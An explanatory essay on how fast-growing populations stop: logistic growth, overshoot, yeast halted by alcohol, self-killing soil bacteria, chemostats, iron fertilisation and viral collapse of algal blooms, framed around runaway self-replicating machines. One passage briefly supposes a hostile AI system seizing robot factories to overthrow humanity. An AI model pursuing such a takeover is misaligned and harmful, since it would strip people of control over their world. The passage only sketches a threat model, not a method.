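# Biological invasions, blooms and plagues: how fast-growing populations are stopped, and what that suggests about self-replicating machines

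## Exponential growth and what can end it

A population grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period of time. Bacteria in fresh broth, rabbits on new pasture and a virus among people never exposed to it all grow this way for a while, until food runs short, predators or parasites become numerous enough to stop them, or people intervene with poison or vaccines. Ecologists and epidemiologists have recorded many of these endings in detail. Their records are relevant to whether the existing world would stop a machine that could copy itself from the materials around it, as it has stopped rabbits and algae.

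A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself which can in turn make copies. Bacteria, rabbits and computer worms are all replicators. A machine replicator is a machine, or a set of factories and robots, that can build more of itself from materials around it. Nobody has built one that runs without human labour, but robots now help to make robots. In September 2026 the company UBTECH started production at a plant in Liuzhou, China, where, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026), some of the company's robots load and carry goods alongside the human staff. UBTECH plans to make a little over 10,000 humanoid robots a year there. At that constant rate, the total number made grows linearly. Growth would become exponential only if the robots also built the next plant, along with the mines, smelters and power stations that supply it.

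### The warning about self-copying machines

The worry about self-replicating machines is older than today's AI. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes a 1972 lecture in which the physicist Freeman Dyson imagined an "egg machine" whose descendants would grow into an industrial complex able to build cities. Dyson thought the machine, if used unwisely, offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster".

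The best-known scenario of runaway self-replicating machines, known as "grey goo", came from the engineer K. Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Drexler imagined assemblers, machines smaller than a living cell that would build things atom by atom. He wrote that artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than solar cells could crowd out real plants, and that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real bacteria. These could blow about like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", in a passage that *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) reprints. Drexler himself compared them to living pests, remarking that people already have enough trouble controlling viruses and fruit flies.

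Sceptics answered that nobody knew how to build an assembler, and Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* added that assemblers, like bacteria, would run out of raw material. Drexler (2004) later backed away from the scenario too, calling it "an obsolete distraction" in *You have been 'grey gooed'*. He argued that factories that do not copy themselves could make the same products more simply, so nobody would have an incentive to do the hard engineering that a runaway replicator would need. He did not think that physical law forbids one. He saw the chief danger in what people would choose to do with powerful technologies while competing with one another.

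That incentive argument is much less reassuring for advanced AI, because the copying itself would be profitable. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes how robot factories could build more robot factories once AI systems can direct robots well enough to replace human manual labour. A single robot probably could not copy itself, but a whole array of factories could, with each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. If the build-up were fast, a country that led in AI and robotics could gain a decisive economic and military advantage over the rest of the world, and a hostile AI system in control of the new factories could overthrow humanity sooner. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that output would double roughly once a year, so a two-year lead would mean about four times the production.

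### Growth rate and doubling time

Ecologists write r for the per-capita growth rate, which is births minus deaths per individual per unit of time. A herd of 1,000 that gains young at a rate of 500 a year and loses animals at a rate of 200 a year has an r of 0.3 per year. As long as r stays constant, a population of N individuals grows at the rate

dN/dt = rN

and after a time t its size is N(0)e^(rt), where N(0) is the number at the start. The doubling time is the time a population takes to become twice as large. Setting e^(rt) equal to 2 gives a doubling time of 0.693 divided by r, or about 2.3 years for the herd.

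Thirty doublings turn one individual into 1,073,741,824, and half of that total appears in the last doubling. After twenty doublings, two thirds of the way through, the population has only just passed a million, about a tenth of one percent of its final size. If the surroundings can feed at most a billion, an observer at that point would see little sign of the population and no food shortage. More food delays the limit only briefly. Twice as much allows one more doubling, and a thousand times as much allows about ten.

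Drexler's calculation also assumes exponential growth. He allowed his replicator a billion atoms, including a wide margin for error, and supposed that it could place a million atoms a second. It would then copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium takes under good conditions. In the passage that Freitas and Merkle reproduce, the first replicator has over 68 billion descendants after ten hours, and in less than a day they weigh a ton. If the atoms are about as heavy as carbon atoms, the 68 billion copies weigh between one and two milligrams, and they reach a ton some eight hours later. However, Drexler had placed the replicator in a bottle of chemicals, which could not hold a ton, so the growth would have ended well before that.

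### Growth with a ceiling

Populations with unlimited resources are very uncommon in nature, as LMU Pressbooks' *6.1 Exponential and Logistic Population Growth* notes. The usual way to put a limit into the mathematics is the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

K is the carrying capacity, the population size that an environment can support indefinitely. The term rN is exponential growth as before, but r is now the per-capita rate when the population is very small. N/K is the share of the capacity already in use, so the term in brackets is the share still free. At 1 percent of K, that term is 0.99 and growth is almost unrestrained. Each individual contributes half as much growth at half of K as at the start, and a tenth as much at 90 percent of K. At K, births and deaths cancel. The population adds the most individuals per unit of time at half of K, where it is already large but still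 has considerable room to grow.

*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* uses a logistic curve that researchers had fitted to Australian surveys of hard coral growing back after most of it had died. The paper gives the growth rate r as 0.91 per year, the carrying capacity K as 79.7 percent of the area and the starting cover as 0.72 percent. We can use these values to calculate how the coral spreads over the reef, and how it would grow without that limit.

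| Years since the start | Cover with no ceiling (% of area) | Cover on the logistic curve (% of area) | Per-capita growth rate on the logistic curve (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 27.9 | 20.8 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 173 | 54.8 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 1,076 | 74.3 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 6,685 | 78.8 | 0.01 |

If nothing limited its growth, the coral would cover the whole sea floor before the sixth year. On the logistic curve, its cover rises by 34 percentage points between years four and six, and by less than five between years eight and ten.

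The early rows show how hard it is to see a limit coming. After two years the exponential and logistic curves differ by 0.2 percentage points, while the scatter in the survey data has a standard deviation of 2.3. A diver measuring the reef then could not have told whether the coral would stop at 80 percent, at 40 percent or not at all. The gap exceeds the scatter only during the fourth year, as the coral approaches a quarter of its carrying capacity, K. *Making Predictions Using Poorly Identified Mathematical Models* describes the logistic equation's solution as near-exponential at early times whenever the starting population is far below K. In *Reproductive Potential and Population Growth of the Worm Enchytraeus buchholzi*, the two curves for laboratory worms lie close together for the first seven days, although over the whole experiment the logistic curve fits the counts acceptably and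 the exponential curve fits them very poorly.

The last column of the table shows density dependence, a change in the per-capita growth rate caused by the population's own density. Often the cause is a shortage of one input, the limiting resource, which runs short before the others the population needs and so limits growth. A population short of nitrogen, for example, does not grow faster with extra light. Freitas applies this rule to hypothetical nanorobots that feed on living matter and finds that sulphur is the scarcest ingredient relative to their needs.

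The carrying capacity, K, need not stay constant, and humans have raised theirs repeatedly. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* recounts a proposal that Pearl and Reed made a century ago, in which a human population follows a series of logistic curves, moving to a higher capacity well before it reaches the old one, so its growth never visibly levels off. Their model described the population of the United States up to 1930, but the country then grew considerably more than the model had implied. An industrial replicator might similarly raise its limits by substituting one resource for another. Binder expects an automated economy to run short only of oil, and he thinks solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants could replace it, though growth would be slower. A carrying capacity calculated from today's inputs could therefore be too low.

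### Delay and overshoot

The logistic equation assumes that the growth rate responds immediately to the current population density. In reality, the response lags because young animals need little food until they grow, predators take time to breed, and governments take time to notice a problem and agree on what to do. Meanwhile, the population keeps growing at a rate set by its earlier, lower density.

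A population can overshoot its limit when its growth rate responds to crowding after a delay. Suppose a population doubles every year when it is sparse, in a place with a carrying capacity of 1,000. Each year it multiplies by 2^(1 − M/1,000), where M is its size one year earlier. Starting from 100, after 50 the year before, it grows to 193, 360, 631 and 982. Its growth rate then still reflects the previous year's 631, so it climbs to 1,269 and then 1,285. The delay also makes it fall too far. It keeps shrinking after it drops below 1,000, because the growth rate still reflects an earlier size above the limit. It reaches 836 before it rises again and settles towards 1,000 in shrinking swings. If M is the current population instead, the population rises to 1,000 without exceeding it.

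Overshoot is growth beyond the level the environment can sustain, followed by decline. Its severity depends on how long the delay is before something limits growth, compared with the population's doubling time. A one-year delay hardly matters to a population that doubles every twenty years, but a population that doubles every month grows about four thousandfold in that time.

The example is also mild, because K stays at 1,000 throughout. That is reasonable when the resource is a flow, such as sunlight or the year's new grass, which arrives again regardless of how much was used before. But a population that depletes a stock, by eating roots as well as leaves or stripping a forest faster than it regrows, lowers its own carrying capacity while it overshoots, and may then crash far below the number that the place could once have supported. A stock can also run out with little warning. If a population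 builds each new individual from the same amount of some finite material, half of the material is still left one doubling time before it runs out.

### Five kinds of check

Most causes that end exponential growth fall into five groups: exhausted resources, accumulated waste, natural enemies, resistant or adapted hosts, and deliberate control. Some can act much earlier than others.

No replicator can grow forever, because every copy takes matter and energy and these eventually run out. Sceptics of grey goo are right about this, but it doesn't guarantee what will be left when growth ends. If the limiting resource is one that people or other species also need, the shortage that stops the replicator will harm them too.

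Waste can stop a population that still has plenty to eat. Yeast, for example, makes alcohol until the alcohol stops its growth. Heat or a toxic by-product might limit self-replicating machines in the same way, but a by-product that harms everything else may be harmless to the machines, and then it would not limit their growth.

Natural enemies are the predators, parasites and diseases that attack a species. Many are replicators themselves and multiply as their victims become common, so they are a powerful check but usually a late one. Insects have parasites and bacteria have viruses that evolved alongside them, and much of humanity's success in living with replicators is due to such enemies rather than human management. A newly designed machine would start with no such enemies. This weakens an otherwise sensible argument for calm from Freitas and Merkle, who point out that humanity has lived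 for thousands of years with things that copy themselves, from horses and insects down to viruses, has managed the risks, and has "every reason to expect this success to continue".

Host resistance can end the growth of replicators that live in or on other organisms. Survivors of an infection may become immune, or individuals that happen to carry resistance may leave more offspring, until each case leads on average to fewer than one new case (this average is the reproduction number, R). This resistance develops only after exposure, so some of the harm comes first. The main exception is vaccination, which is also a form of deliberate control.

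Deliberate control covers culling, poisoning, quarantine, vaccination and any other intentional measure. Of the five, only deliberate control can begin while the population is still tiny, provided that somebody is watching. It can even begin before the replicator exists. Design guidelines that Freitas and Merkle helped to draft would make self-copying devices depend on an artificial "vitamin" found in no natural environment. But control lasts only as long as people want it. *Declining harbour seal abundance in a previously recovering meta-population* reports that seal numbers in the Kattegat and Skagerrak, the straits between Denmark, Sweden and Norway, grew exponentially after governments protected the animals from hunting in the 1970s, and again after a virus outbreak in 1988. With robots, the larger problem may be that people won't want control. Binder doubts that governments could hold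 back an automated economy for long, since any country that allowed one would soon be vastly richer than its neighbours.

Weather differs from all of these because it can end growth at any population density. A hard frost may kill nine tenths of an insect population whether the insects are crowded or sparse. Such a loss can end an outbreak for the year, and observers can easily mistake it for a population reaching its limit, but it doesn't set a maximum population size. If mild weather returns while food is plentiful, the survivors can make up the loss in about 3.3 doubling times.

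## Microbes in a closed flask, stopped by their own waste

A closed flask of microbes is about the simplest case of a fast-growing population that stops. In this setup, called a batch culture, microbiologists put a few cells into a fixed amount of food and then add and remove nothing. The flask has no predators, so growth ends either because an ingredient runs out or because of something the microbes release.

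### The growth curve

Textbooks divide the growth of a batch culture into four phases. In the lag phase, the cells adjust to the new medium and the population barely grows. In the exponential phase it grows at a constant per-capita rate, in the stationary phase it stops growing, and in the death phase it shrinks. Monod (1949), in *The Growth of Bacterial Cultures*, adds a short phase before the exponential phase, in which growth speeds up, and another after it, in which growth slows down. He notes that any of the phases may be missing, and that the slowing phase is often too brief to notice.

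T. Carlson published a well-known set of yeast measurements in 1913. The table gives every third hour of the record in *Data Set for Chapter 2*, with doubling times calculated from it.

| Hours | Amount of yeast (arbitrary units) | Average doubling time over the previous three hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6 | |
| 3 | 47.2 | 1.3 hours |
| 6 | 174.6 | 1.6 hours |
| 9 | 441.0 | 2.2 hours |
| 12 | 594.8 | 7 hours |
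| 15 | 651.1 | 23 hours |
| 18 | 661.8 | 128 hours |

The yeast grew 69-fold, or about six doublings. The record has no visible lag and ends before any decline. The growth follows a logistic curve well, and the yeast added the most in the eighth hour, when it was close to half its final amount. Raymond Pearl later analysed Carlson's experiments (Brunner 2014, *Assessing Population Growth*).

### What stopped the yeast

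A shortage of food and a build-up of poison can both produce the S-shape of the logistic curve, so a good fit isn't enough to tell why growth stopped. Monod lists three usual causes: the nutrients run out, toxic products accumulate, or the balance of ions changes, especially the acidity. One way to tell them apart is to add more food. If a single nutrient limits growth, the final crop rises in proportion to the amount supplied. Monod cites purple bacteria fed on acetate, which produced 0.18 mg of growth per millilitre from 0.5 mg of acetate, 0.36 from 1 mg and 1.12 from 3 mg. If waste limits growth, extra food increases the crop little or not at all.

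The Soviet biologist Georgii Gause argued in the early 1930s that alcohol, rather than a lack of sugar, ended the growth of yeast in nearly airless test tubes. Much of his evidence came from experiments that Oscar Richards had published in 1928. When Richards replaced the medium every three hours, the yeast kept growing exponentially, while an undisturbed culture levelled off. That culture still had plenty of sugar when growth stopped, and young cells added then could still multiply a little. The old cells were still budding, but the buds died as soon as they separated. When Richards added 1.2 percent alcohol at the start, the final crop of yeast was only 65 percent of normal.

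Another researcher, Klem, used a different medium and found that alcohol began to slow growth only above 3 percent. Gause repeated the test in his own medium, and his results agreed with Richards's. Adding 1 percent alcohol clearly reduced the crop, and his cultures stopped growing at about 2 percent.

That figure looks low today. The yeast in *A system based network approach to ethanol tolerance in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* still grew at 8 percent alcohol, though slowly. A shortage of oxygen may have contributed in Gause's tubes. *Anaerobic growth of Saccharomyces cerevisiae CEN.PK113-7D* recounts reports from the 1950s that yeast growing without air needs a supply of a sterol and an unsaturated fatty acid, although at least one laboratory strain can do without the fatty acid. Cells pass their stock of these membrane materials on to their daughters, but *Improved bioethanol productivity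 through gas flow rate-driven self-cycling fermentation* says this helps for only four or five generations. Replacing the medium would have brought in some oxygen as well as removing alcohol, so that experiment can't separate the two effects. The added-alcohol test is better evidence because it shows that alcohol lowered the limit, though not that alcohol alone set it.

### From sugar to alcohol

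Yeast turns each molecule of glucose into two of ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, and two of carbon dioxide:

C₆H₁₂O₆ → 2 C₂H₅OH + 2 CO₂

Fermenting 180 g of glucose gives at most 92 g of ethanol and 88 g of carbon dioxide. A litre with 200 g of sugar can therefore produce about 102 g of ethanol, or 13 percent alcohol by volume. Real yields are lower because some of the sugar goes into new cells and by-products such as glycerol.

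Many yeasts stop growing near that level. *Modelling of end-product inhibition in fermentation* (Straathof, 2023) collects published limits for microbes that ferment glucose to ethanol at 30 °C. On average, their growth stopped at 89 g of ethanol per litre, or about 11 percent by volume, even with ample nutrients. Strains differ considerably. *Selection of highly stress-tolerant yeast strains relevant for bioethanol fermentation* (Canseco Grellet, Bautista-Gallego and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen strains from Argentine distilleries that all grew well on plates with 8 percent alcohol. At 12 percent, seven didn't grow and six grew weakly. The wine yeasts in *Oenological Characteristics of Selected Saccharomyces and Non-Saccharomyces Isolates* still reached 20 to 30 percent of their normal growth at 16 percent alcohol.

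Yeast also keeps making alcohol, its waste product, after it stops multiplying. In the studies that Straathof compared, alcohol production stopped at a concentration 49 percent higher, on average, than the one that stopped growth. One wine strain in *Comparative Polygenic Analysis of Maximal Ethanol Accumulation Capacity* reached 18.4 percent alcohol when given 33 percent glucose.

Yeast may stop growing with sugar left because another nutrient has run out, so leftover sugar alone doesn't show that alcohol ended the growth. According to *Diversity and adaptive evolution of Saccharomyces wine yeast*, wine yeast typically grows for only 24 to 36 hours and ferments 50 to 80 percent of the sugar afterwards. *Efficient ammonium uptake and mobilization of vacuolar arginine by Saccharomyces cerevisiae* identifies nitrogen as the limiting nutrient in most grape juice. In *Use of chemostat cultures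 mimicking different phases of wine fermentations*, Vázquez-Lima, Silva and colleagues (2014) followed a wine fermentation in artificial grape juice with 240 g of sugar per litre. Exponential growth ended after about 17 hours as nitrogen ran low. They attribute the gradual halt in growth after hour 60 to both the lack of nitrogen and the rising alcohol, which finally reached 11.7 percent.

### A growth equation that includes waste

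A common way to describe growth under both limits is to multiply the maximum growth rate by one factor for food and another for waste:

μ = μ_max × S/(K_s + S) × (1 − P/P_max)

Here μ is the per-capita growth rate, which microbiologists write as μ instead of r, and μ_max is its highest value. S is the sugar concentration, and K_s is the concentration at which a shortage of sugar alone would halve the growth rate. P is the waste concentration, and P_max is the level that stops growth. When S is a hundred times K_s, the food factor is 0.99, so lack of sugar barely slows growth. Even then, the cells don't grow if P has reached P_max, because the waste factor is zero.

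Yeast in *A system based network approach* grew at 0.438 per hour without alcohol and 0.078 per hour at 8 percent alcohol, so its doubling time rose from 1.6 to 8.9 hours. A straight line through those two rates reaches zero at 9.7 percent, and growth was undetectable at 10 percent.

*Advancing hybrid modeling of Saccharomyces cerevisiae fermentation with mixed carbon sources* replaces the linear last factor with K/(K + P), where K is a constant. This factor shrinks as alcohol accumulates but never reaches zero. Real cultures do stop, so Straathof advises against such formulas at high concentrations.

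The equation also explains why a population limited by waste can follow a logistic curve. Suppose sugar is plentiful and each unit of yeast leaves behind a fixed amount of alcohol, a. Then P equals aN, and the growth equation becomes

dN/dt = μ_max N(1 − aN/P_max)

This is the logistic equation with a carrying capacity of P_max/a. Gause reasoned similarly, measuring the remaining room for growth by how far the alcohol was below its critical level. As with extra food, doubling the microbes' tolerance allows the population to double only once more. Straathof notes that efforts to make microbes more tolerant do not seem to have raised their limits more than twofold.

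### Acids from bacteria

Many bacteria release acids instead of alcohol. *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, excretes acetate when it grows quickly on glucose, and lactic acid bacteria release lactic acid, which sours milk. According to Straathof's survey, 60 g of acetate per litre stops *E. coli* in a neutral medium, and 47 to 75 g of lactate per litre stops several lactic acid bacteria.

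These limits depend strongly on pH, the scale of acidity on which 7 is neutral and lower numbers are more acidic. Acid molecules that keep their hydrogen can pass back into the cell, where they release it and acidify the interior. The cell must then use energy to pump the hydrogen out. The share of acetic acid in this form rises from about 0.6 percent at pH 7 to about 36 percent at pH 5. As a culture produces more acid, it lowers the pH and so makes the acid it released earlier more harmful.

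### Bacteria that kill their whole population

The flask cultures described so far slow down and then level off. Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018), in *Ecological suicide in microbes*, found a soil bacterium, a species of *Paenibacillus*, that goes straight from growth to extinction. They grew it in a medium with 1 percent glucose, a few other nutrients and only a little buffer, a substance that resists changes in acidity. Every hour they measured the pH and counted the living cells by growing colonies on plates. The bacteria multiplied and released acids that lowered the pH from 7 to about 4, and then they suddenly began to die. After 24 hours no cell in the sample formed a colony, although the plates might have missed cells that needed more than two days to recover.

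To test whether acidity was killing the cells, Ratzke and colleagues added more buffer and changed nothing else. A little more buffer slowed the deaths, and ten times the original amount prevented them. This is much stronger evidence that acidity was the cause than the fact that the cells died as the pH fell.

They then varied the starting number of cells. The population always died with little buffer and always survived with plenty. With an intermediate amount, dense cultures died within a day while sparse ones grew, because fewer cells made less acid in that time. This is the reverse of an Allee effect, in which small populations grow more slowly per head and, if the effect is strong, die out below a threshold size. *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions* reports such a threshold in *Corynebacterium ammoniagenes*, which makes its medium more alkaline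 and grows better as a result. If there are too few cells, they cannot raise the pH enough to survive.

The same dependence on density could produce cycles. Ratzke and colleagues moved a hundredth of each culture into fresh medium every day. At the intermediate buffer level, a dense culture would crash and leave few survivors, so the next day's culture started sparse and could recover. The pattern varied considerably between repeats.

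At low concentrations of glucose, their food, the bacteria stayed sparse, hardly changed the pH and survived, but from around 0.2 percent glucose they could grow enough to kill themselves. Moderate doses of an antibiotic, alcohol or salt saved the population by slowing its growth, while high doses killed it.

Other soil bacteria behave like *Paenibacillus*. Ratzke and colleagues screened 119 soil bacteria and tested 21 of those that changed the pH most. Five died out with little buffer but grew with more, and another four grew more slowly. Because the tested strains were the most extreme, this proportion can't be applied to soil bacteria in general. Natural soil is also less isolated than a laboratory tube, though the researchers found that it was slightly less buffered than their medium.

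The researchers suggest that evolution hasn't removed this trait because a bacterium gains by using glucose quickly, while the acid it makes harms all its neighbours equally. A single cell that used glucose more slowly would get less food and still die in the acid.

Fast growth may also make a cell more vulnerable to waste. A growing cell normally dilutes a poison by making new material. *Inhibition of bacterial growth by antibiotics* (2025) mathematically models a waste product that binds to the cell's self-copying parts and blocks them. In the model, under some conditions, faster growth in a closed compartment increases the ratio of blocked to working parts because dilution doesn't keep up.

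### Taking the waste away

A chemostat does continuously what Richards did every three hours. Fresh medium flows into a stirred vessel at a constant rate, and the same volume of used medium flows out, carrying waste and cells with it. If D is the fraction of the contents replaced per hour, the population changes at the rate

dN/dt = (μ − D)N

When μ is greater than D, the cells become denser and their waste builds up until μ falls to D. When μ is less than D, the outflow thins the culture until μ rises to D. The population settles where growth replaces the cells that flow out. If D is higher than the cells' maximum growth rate, the flow washes them all out.

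Vázquez-Lima and colleagues used this to hold wine yeast at particular stages of fermentation. In one chemostat they replaced the contents every 3.7 hours, which kept the yeast growing at 0.27 per hour, close to its maximum of 0.29. In another, a full replacement took 5.9 days, and the yeast grew at only 0.007 per hour.

The number of cells in the vessel is still limited, but the total number produced is not. If the yeast that stops at 9.7 percent alcohol has ample sugar and D is set to half its maximum growth rate, then by the equation above it settles at half the alcohol and half the density of a finished batch. It keeps growing, and in a week the outflow carries away about 18 times as much yeast as one batch would yield. A river or the open air could likewise carry away a machine replicator's chemical waste, though heat is harder to get rid of. The waste might then harm whatever lies downstream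 long before it slowed the machines.

A second species can lift the limit without any outflow by consuming the waste. Its population grows as the waste accumulates, so after some delay it can keep pace with the producer. Yeast can also consume its own waste if it has air. *Growth characteristics of freeze-tolerant baker's yeast Saccharomyces cerevisiae AFY* reports that after the yeast used up its glucose, it kept growing on the alcohol it had made, at up to 0.07 per hour. On a far larger scale, animals breathe the oxygen that cyanobacteria first released as waste.

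Neighbours do not always help, however. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics in microbial interactions* notes that one species' changes to the pH can promote or inhibit the growth of another. The bacteria that make vinegar remove alcohol by turning it into acetic acid, and one study in Straathof's survey found that baker's yeast stopped growing at 10.5 g of acetate per litre. The bacteria could make that much acid from about 1 percent alcohol, which most yeasts tolerate easily. A partner that broke the alcohol down completely to carbon dioxide would help the yeast more, since most of the gas would bubble away.

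## How marine algal blooms end

Algae in the sea, unlike yeast in a flask, face currents that dilute them and other organisms that eat or infect them. Most are single cells that drift in the sunlit surface water, and they carry out about half of the world's photosynthesis. A bloom is a rapid increase in their numbers, which can colour thousands of square kilometres of sea. Most blooms end within weeks or a few months. The cause is often hard to establish, because nutrients run low, grazers multiply and viruses spread at about the same time.

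### How a bloom starts

Algae need light and nutrients, and most of the nutrients come from deep water. Dead matter sinks and decays there in the dark, so nitrate and phosphate build up. Winter storms and cooling stir the sea and bring these nutrients to the surface, but the same mixing carries the algae down into the dark. In spring the sun warms the surface water, which then floats on the colder water beneath. This layering, called stratification, keeps the algae in the light.

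In 1953 the Norwegian oceanographer Harald Sverdrup turned this into a rule. Algae photosynthesise only near the surface but use up energy at every depth, so there is a critical depth of mixing at which the energy they gain equals the energy they lose. If the sea mixes deeper than that, the population shrinks. A bloom can start once the mixed layer becomes shallower than the critical depth.

The algae also have to outgrow their grazers. Some of these, such as ciliates, are single cells that can divide about as fast as the algae. Others are small crustaceans called copepods, which take weeks to mature, so their numbers lag behind a sudden increase in food. Winter mixing helps the algae by spreading them and their grazers through more water. If the volume doubles, each alga meets half as many grazers.

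### How much algae the nutrients can support

The oceanographer Alfred Redfield found in the 1930s that plankton from different seas contained carbon, nitrogen and phosphorus in similar proportions. The usual figure, the Redfield ratio, is 106 atoms of carbon to 16 of nitrogen and 1 of phosphorus. Seawater has plenty of carbon, so nitrogen or phosphorus normally runs short first.

Each atom of nitrogen therefore supports 106/16, or about 6.6, atoms of algal carbon. A litre of seawater with 10 micromoles of nitrate can support 66 micromoles of carbon, which weighs 0.8 milligrams. If the top 50 metres of the sea hold nitrate at that concentration, they can support about 40 grams of algal carbon under each square metre of surface.

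In 2018, researchers near Bergen, Norway, filled floating plastic bags with fjord water and fed the algae in it, adding a total of 20.8 micromoles of nitrate per litre (Mayers, Skaar and colleagues, 2024, *Mortality partitioning between viral lysis and microzooplankton grazing in successive phytoplankton blooms*). At the Redfield ratio of carbon to nitrogen, that is enough for algae containing 138 micromoles of carbon per litre. The main bloom consisted of *Emiliania huxleyi*, a single-celled alga with a shell of chalk plates. Each cell contains about 0.68 picomoles of organic carbon, so the added nitrate could support about 200,000 cells per millilitre. The alga grew from fewer than 100 cells per millilitre to a peak of 110,000. That is about ten doublings, and the added nitrate could have supported less than one more.

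This ceiling is approximate because other algae took some of the nitrate, the fjord water added some, and real algae depart from the average ratio. *Viral infection switches the balance between bacterial and eukaryotic recyclers* (Vincent, Gralka and colleagues, 2023) found that the second bloom in the same experiment was short of nitrate, not phosphate. By the average ratio, the added phosphate should have run out first, since it would support only 106 micromoles of carbon.

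A nutrient shortage explains why algae stop multiplying, but it is a weaker explanation for why they disappear. Starved cells can survive for a while, and grazers excrete nitrogen that other algae then use. A sudden collapse therefore usually requires another cause of death.

### Adding iron to the ocean

Algae are sparse in roughly a third of the ocean, even though nitrate and phosphate remain plentiful there all year. The American oceanographer John Martin proposed in the late 1980s that these waters lack iron, which algae need in tiny amounts. Researchers have tested this by pouring dissolved iron into patches of open sea, which removes the iron limit on growth without removing the others.

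In 1995 the IronEx II expedition added about 450 kg of iron to some 70 square kilometres of the equatorial Pacific, in three doses over a week. Kenneth Coale and colleagues reported in 1996 that chlorophyll, the green pigment oceanographers use to estimate the amount of algae, had risen more than twentyfold. The algae had used up only about half of the nitrate when the iron disappeared from the surface water and the bloom faded. Diatoms, fairly large algae with glassy shells, accounted for most of the increase. Small algae also divided faster, but their fast-breeding grazers largely kept up with them.

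In 2004 the EIFEX expedition fertilised a patch of the Southern Ocean at the centre of a large eddy, which kept the patch together. A bloom of diatoms peaked in the fourth week, and many of them then died and tangled into slimy clumps. Victor Smetacek and colleagues (2012) concluded that at least half of the bloom's biomass sank below 1,000 metres, although each line of evidence had considerable uncertainties. Five years later the LOHAFEX expedition fertilised Southern Ocean water that had very little silicon, which diatoms need for their shells. The bloom was much smaller, grazers ate much of it, and little sank.

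These experiments are strong evidence for the iron limit, because the researchers added the iron themselves and algae outside the patches did not bloom. But the algae grew only until the iron ran out again or something else stopped them.

### Grazing and Behrenfeld's hypothesis

Older explanations of blooms focus on how fast algae divide, which depends on light and nutrients. The American oceanographer Michael Behrenfeld argues that this neglects the death rate, which in the sea is nearly as high as the division rate. If algae divide at a rate of 0.50 per day and die at 0.45, the population grows at 0.05 per day and doubles every 14 days, which still multiplies it about 150-fold in 100 days. An 11 percent rise in the death rate, or a 10 percent fall in the division rate, would stop this growth. Replicators that copied themselves as fast as the algae divide but had no enemies would double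 in number every 1.4 days.

In 2010 Behrenfeld used nine years of satellite data from the subarctic Atlantic to test Sverdrup's rule. He found that the total amount of algae began to increase in winter, when mixing was deepest and light was poor. Net growth was as likely to peak in midwinter as in spring. He attributed this to winter mixing, which diluted the algae and their grazers so they met less often. In spring the algae divide faster, but the shallower layer brings them back into close contact with growing numbers of grazers.

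Behrenfeld and Emmanuel Boss extended this to the end of a bloom in 2014. In their view, algae stay ahead of their grazers only while their division rate keeps rising. Once it levels off, the losses catch up, even if the water still contains plenty of nutrients.

One weakness of the satellite evidence is that satellites measure only the surface, so Behrenfeld had to calculate the total by multiplying the surface concentration by the depth of the mixed layer. When that layer deepens in winter, the total can rise even as each litre of water holds fewer algae. Supporters of the older account can accept a slow winter increase and still attribute the visible spring surge to better light. John Taylor and Raffaele Ferrari proposed a version of this in 2011, in which the surge begins when the sea surface stops cooling and the turbulence dies down. The two sides disagree about whether division or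 loss changes more. Behrenfeld's view seems to explain the IronEx II result well, since iron sped up division in both large and small algae, and the large ones that escaped grazing bloomed most.

### Viruses in the Norwegian enclosures

Blooms of *E. huxleyi* turn the sea milky, and until the 1990s researchers knew little about why they vanished. Bratbak, Egge and Heldal (1993), in *Viral mortality of the marine alga Emiliania huxleyi*, grew blooms in 11-cubic-metre enclosures near Bergen, with different supplies of nitrate and phosphate. They counted the algae and a distinctive large virus, which they found inside the cells and around burst ones. The table gives their results for eight enclosures.

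| Nutrients at the peak of the bloom | Enclosures | *E. huxleyi* | Large viruses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrate and phosphate plentiful | 2 | Collapsed | Increased |
| Nitrate low, phosphate plentiful | 2 | Collapsed | Increased |
| Nitrate plentiful, phosphate low | 2 | Did not collapse | No marked increase |
| Both low | 2 | Collapsed | No marked increase |

The first row is the best evidence against starvation as a general explanation. The alga collapsed while nutrients remained, and other species then bloomed in the same water. In one of the two enclosures, a fine mesh had already removed the larger grazers. The last row shows that *E. huxleyi* can collapse without a virus outbreak. Bratbak and colleagues suggest that competition with other algae for nutrients might explain that collapse. They think a phosphate shortage may have limited the viruses in the third row, because viruses contain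 a lot of phosphorus-rich genetic material relative to protein.

Bratbak and colleagues estimated how many cells the viruses killed by dividing the number of new viruses by 500, roughly the number each burst cell released. By this estimate, viruses caused 25 to 100 percent of the net deaths. The range is wide partly because nobody knew exactly how fast viruses decay. The researchers also counted viruses in a natural bloom off Norway in 1990. Over six days the algae fell from 13 million to 7 million cells per litre, while algal viruses rose from 350 million to 1.4 billion. Viral infection accounts for about a third of this loss if no viruses decayed, and all of it if they decayed at 0.4 per day, the average rate in the enclosures.

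Bratbak and colleagues thought viruses were the simplest explanation for the collapses, but allowed that the viruses and the collapses might only have coincided. The 2018 experiment was a better test because infection came to differ naturally between bags that started almost identical. Vincent and colleagues followed seven blooms for 24 days. Two bags ended up with high concentrations of the virus, and two others with about a thousandth as much. Towards the end, the two bags with the most virus had up to 90 percent fewer *E. huxleyi* than the others. Differences in virus concentration accounted for 92 percent of the variation in algal density among the four open bags and 99 percent among the three covered ones. These percentages are weaker evidence than the size of the difference in algal numbers, because a straight line easily fits three or four points.

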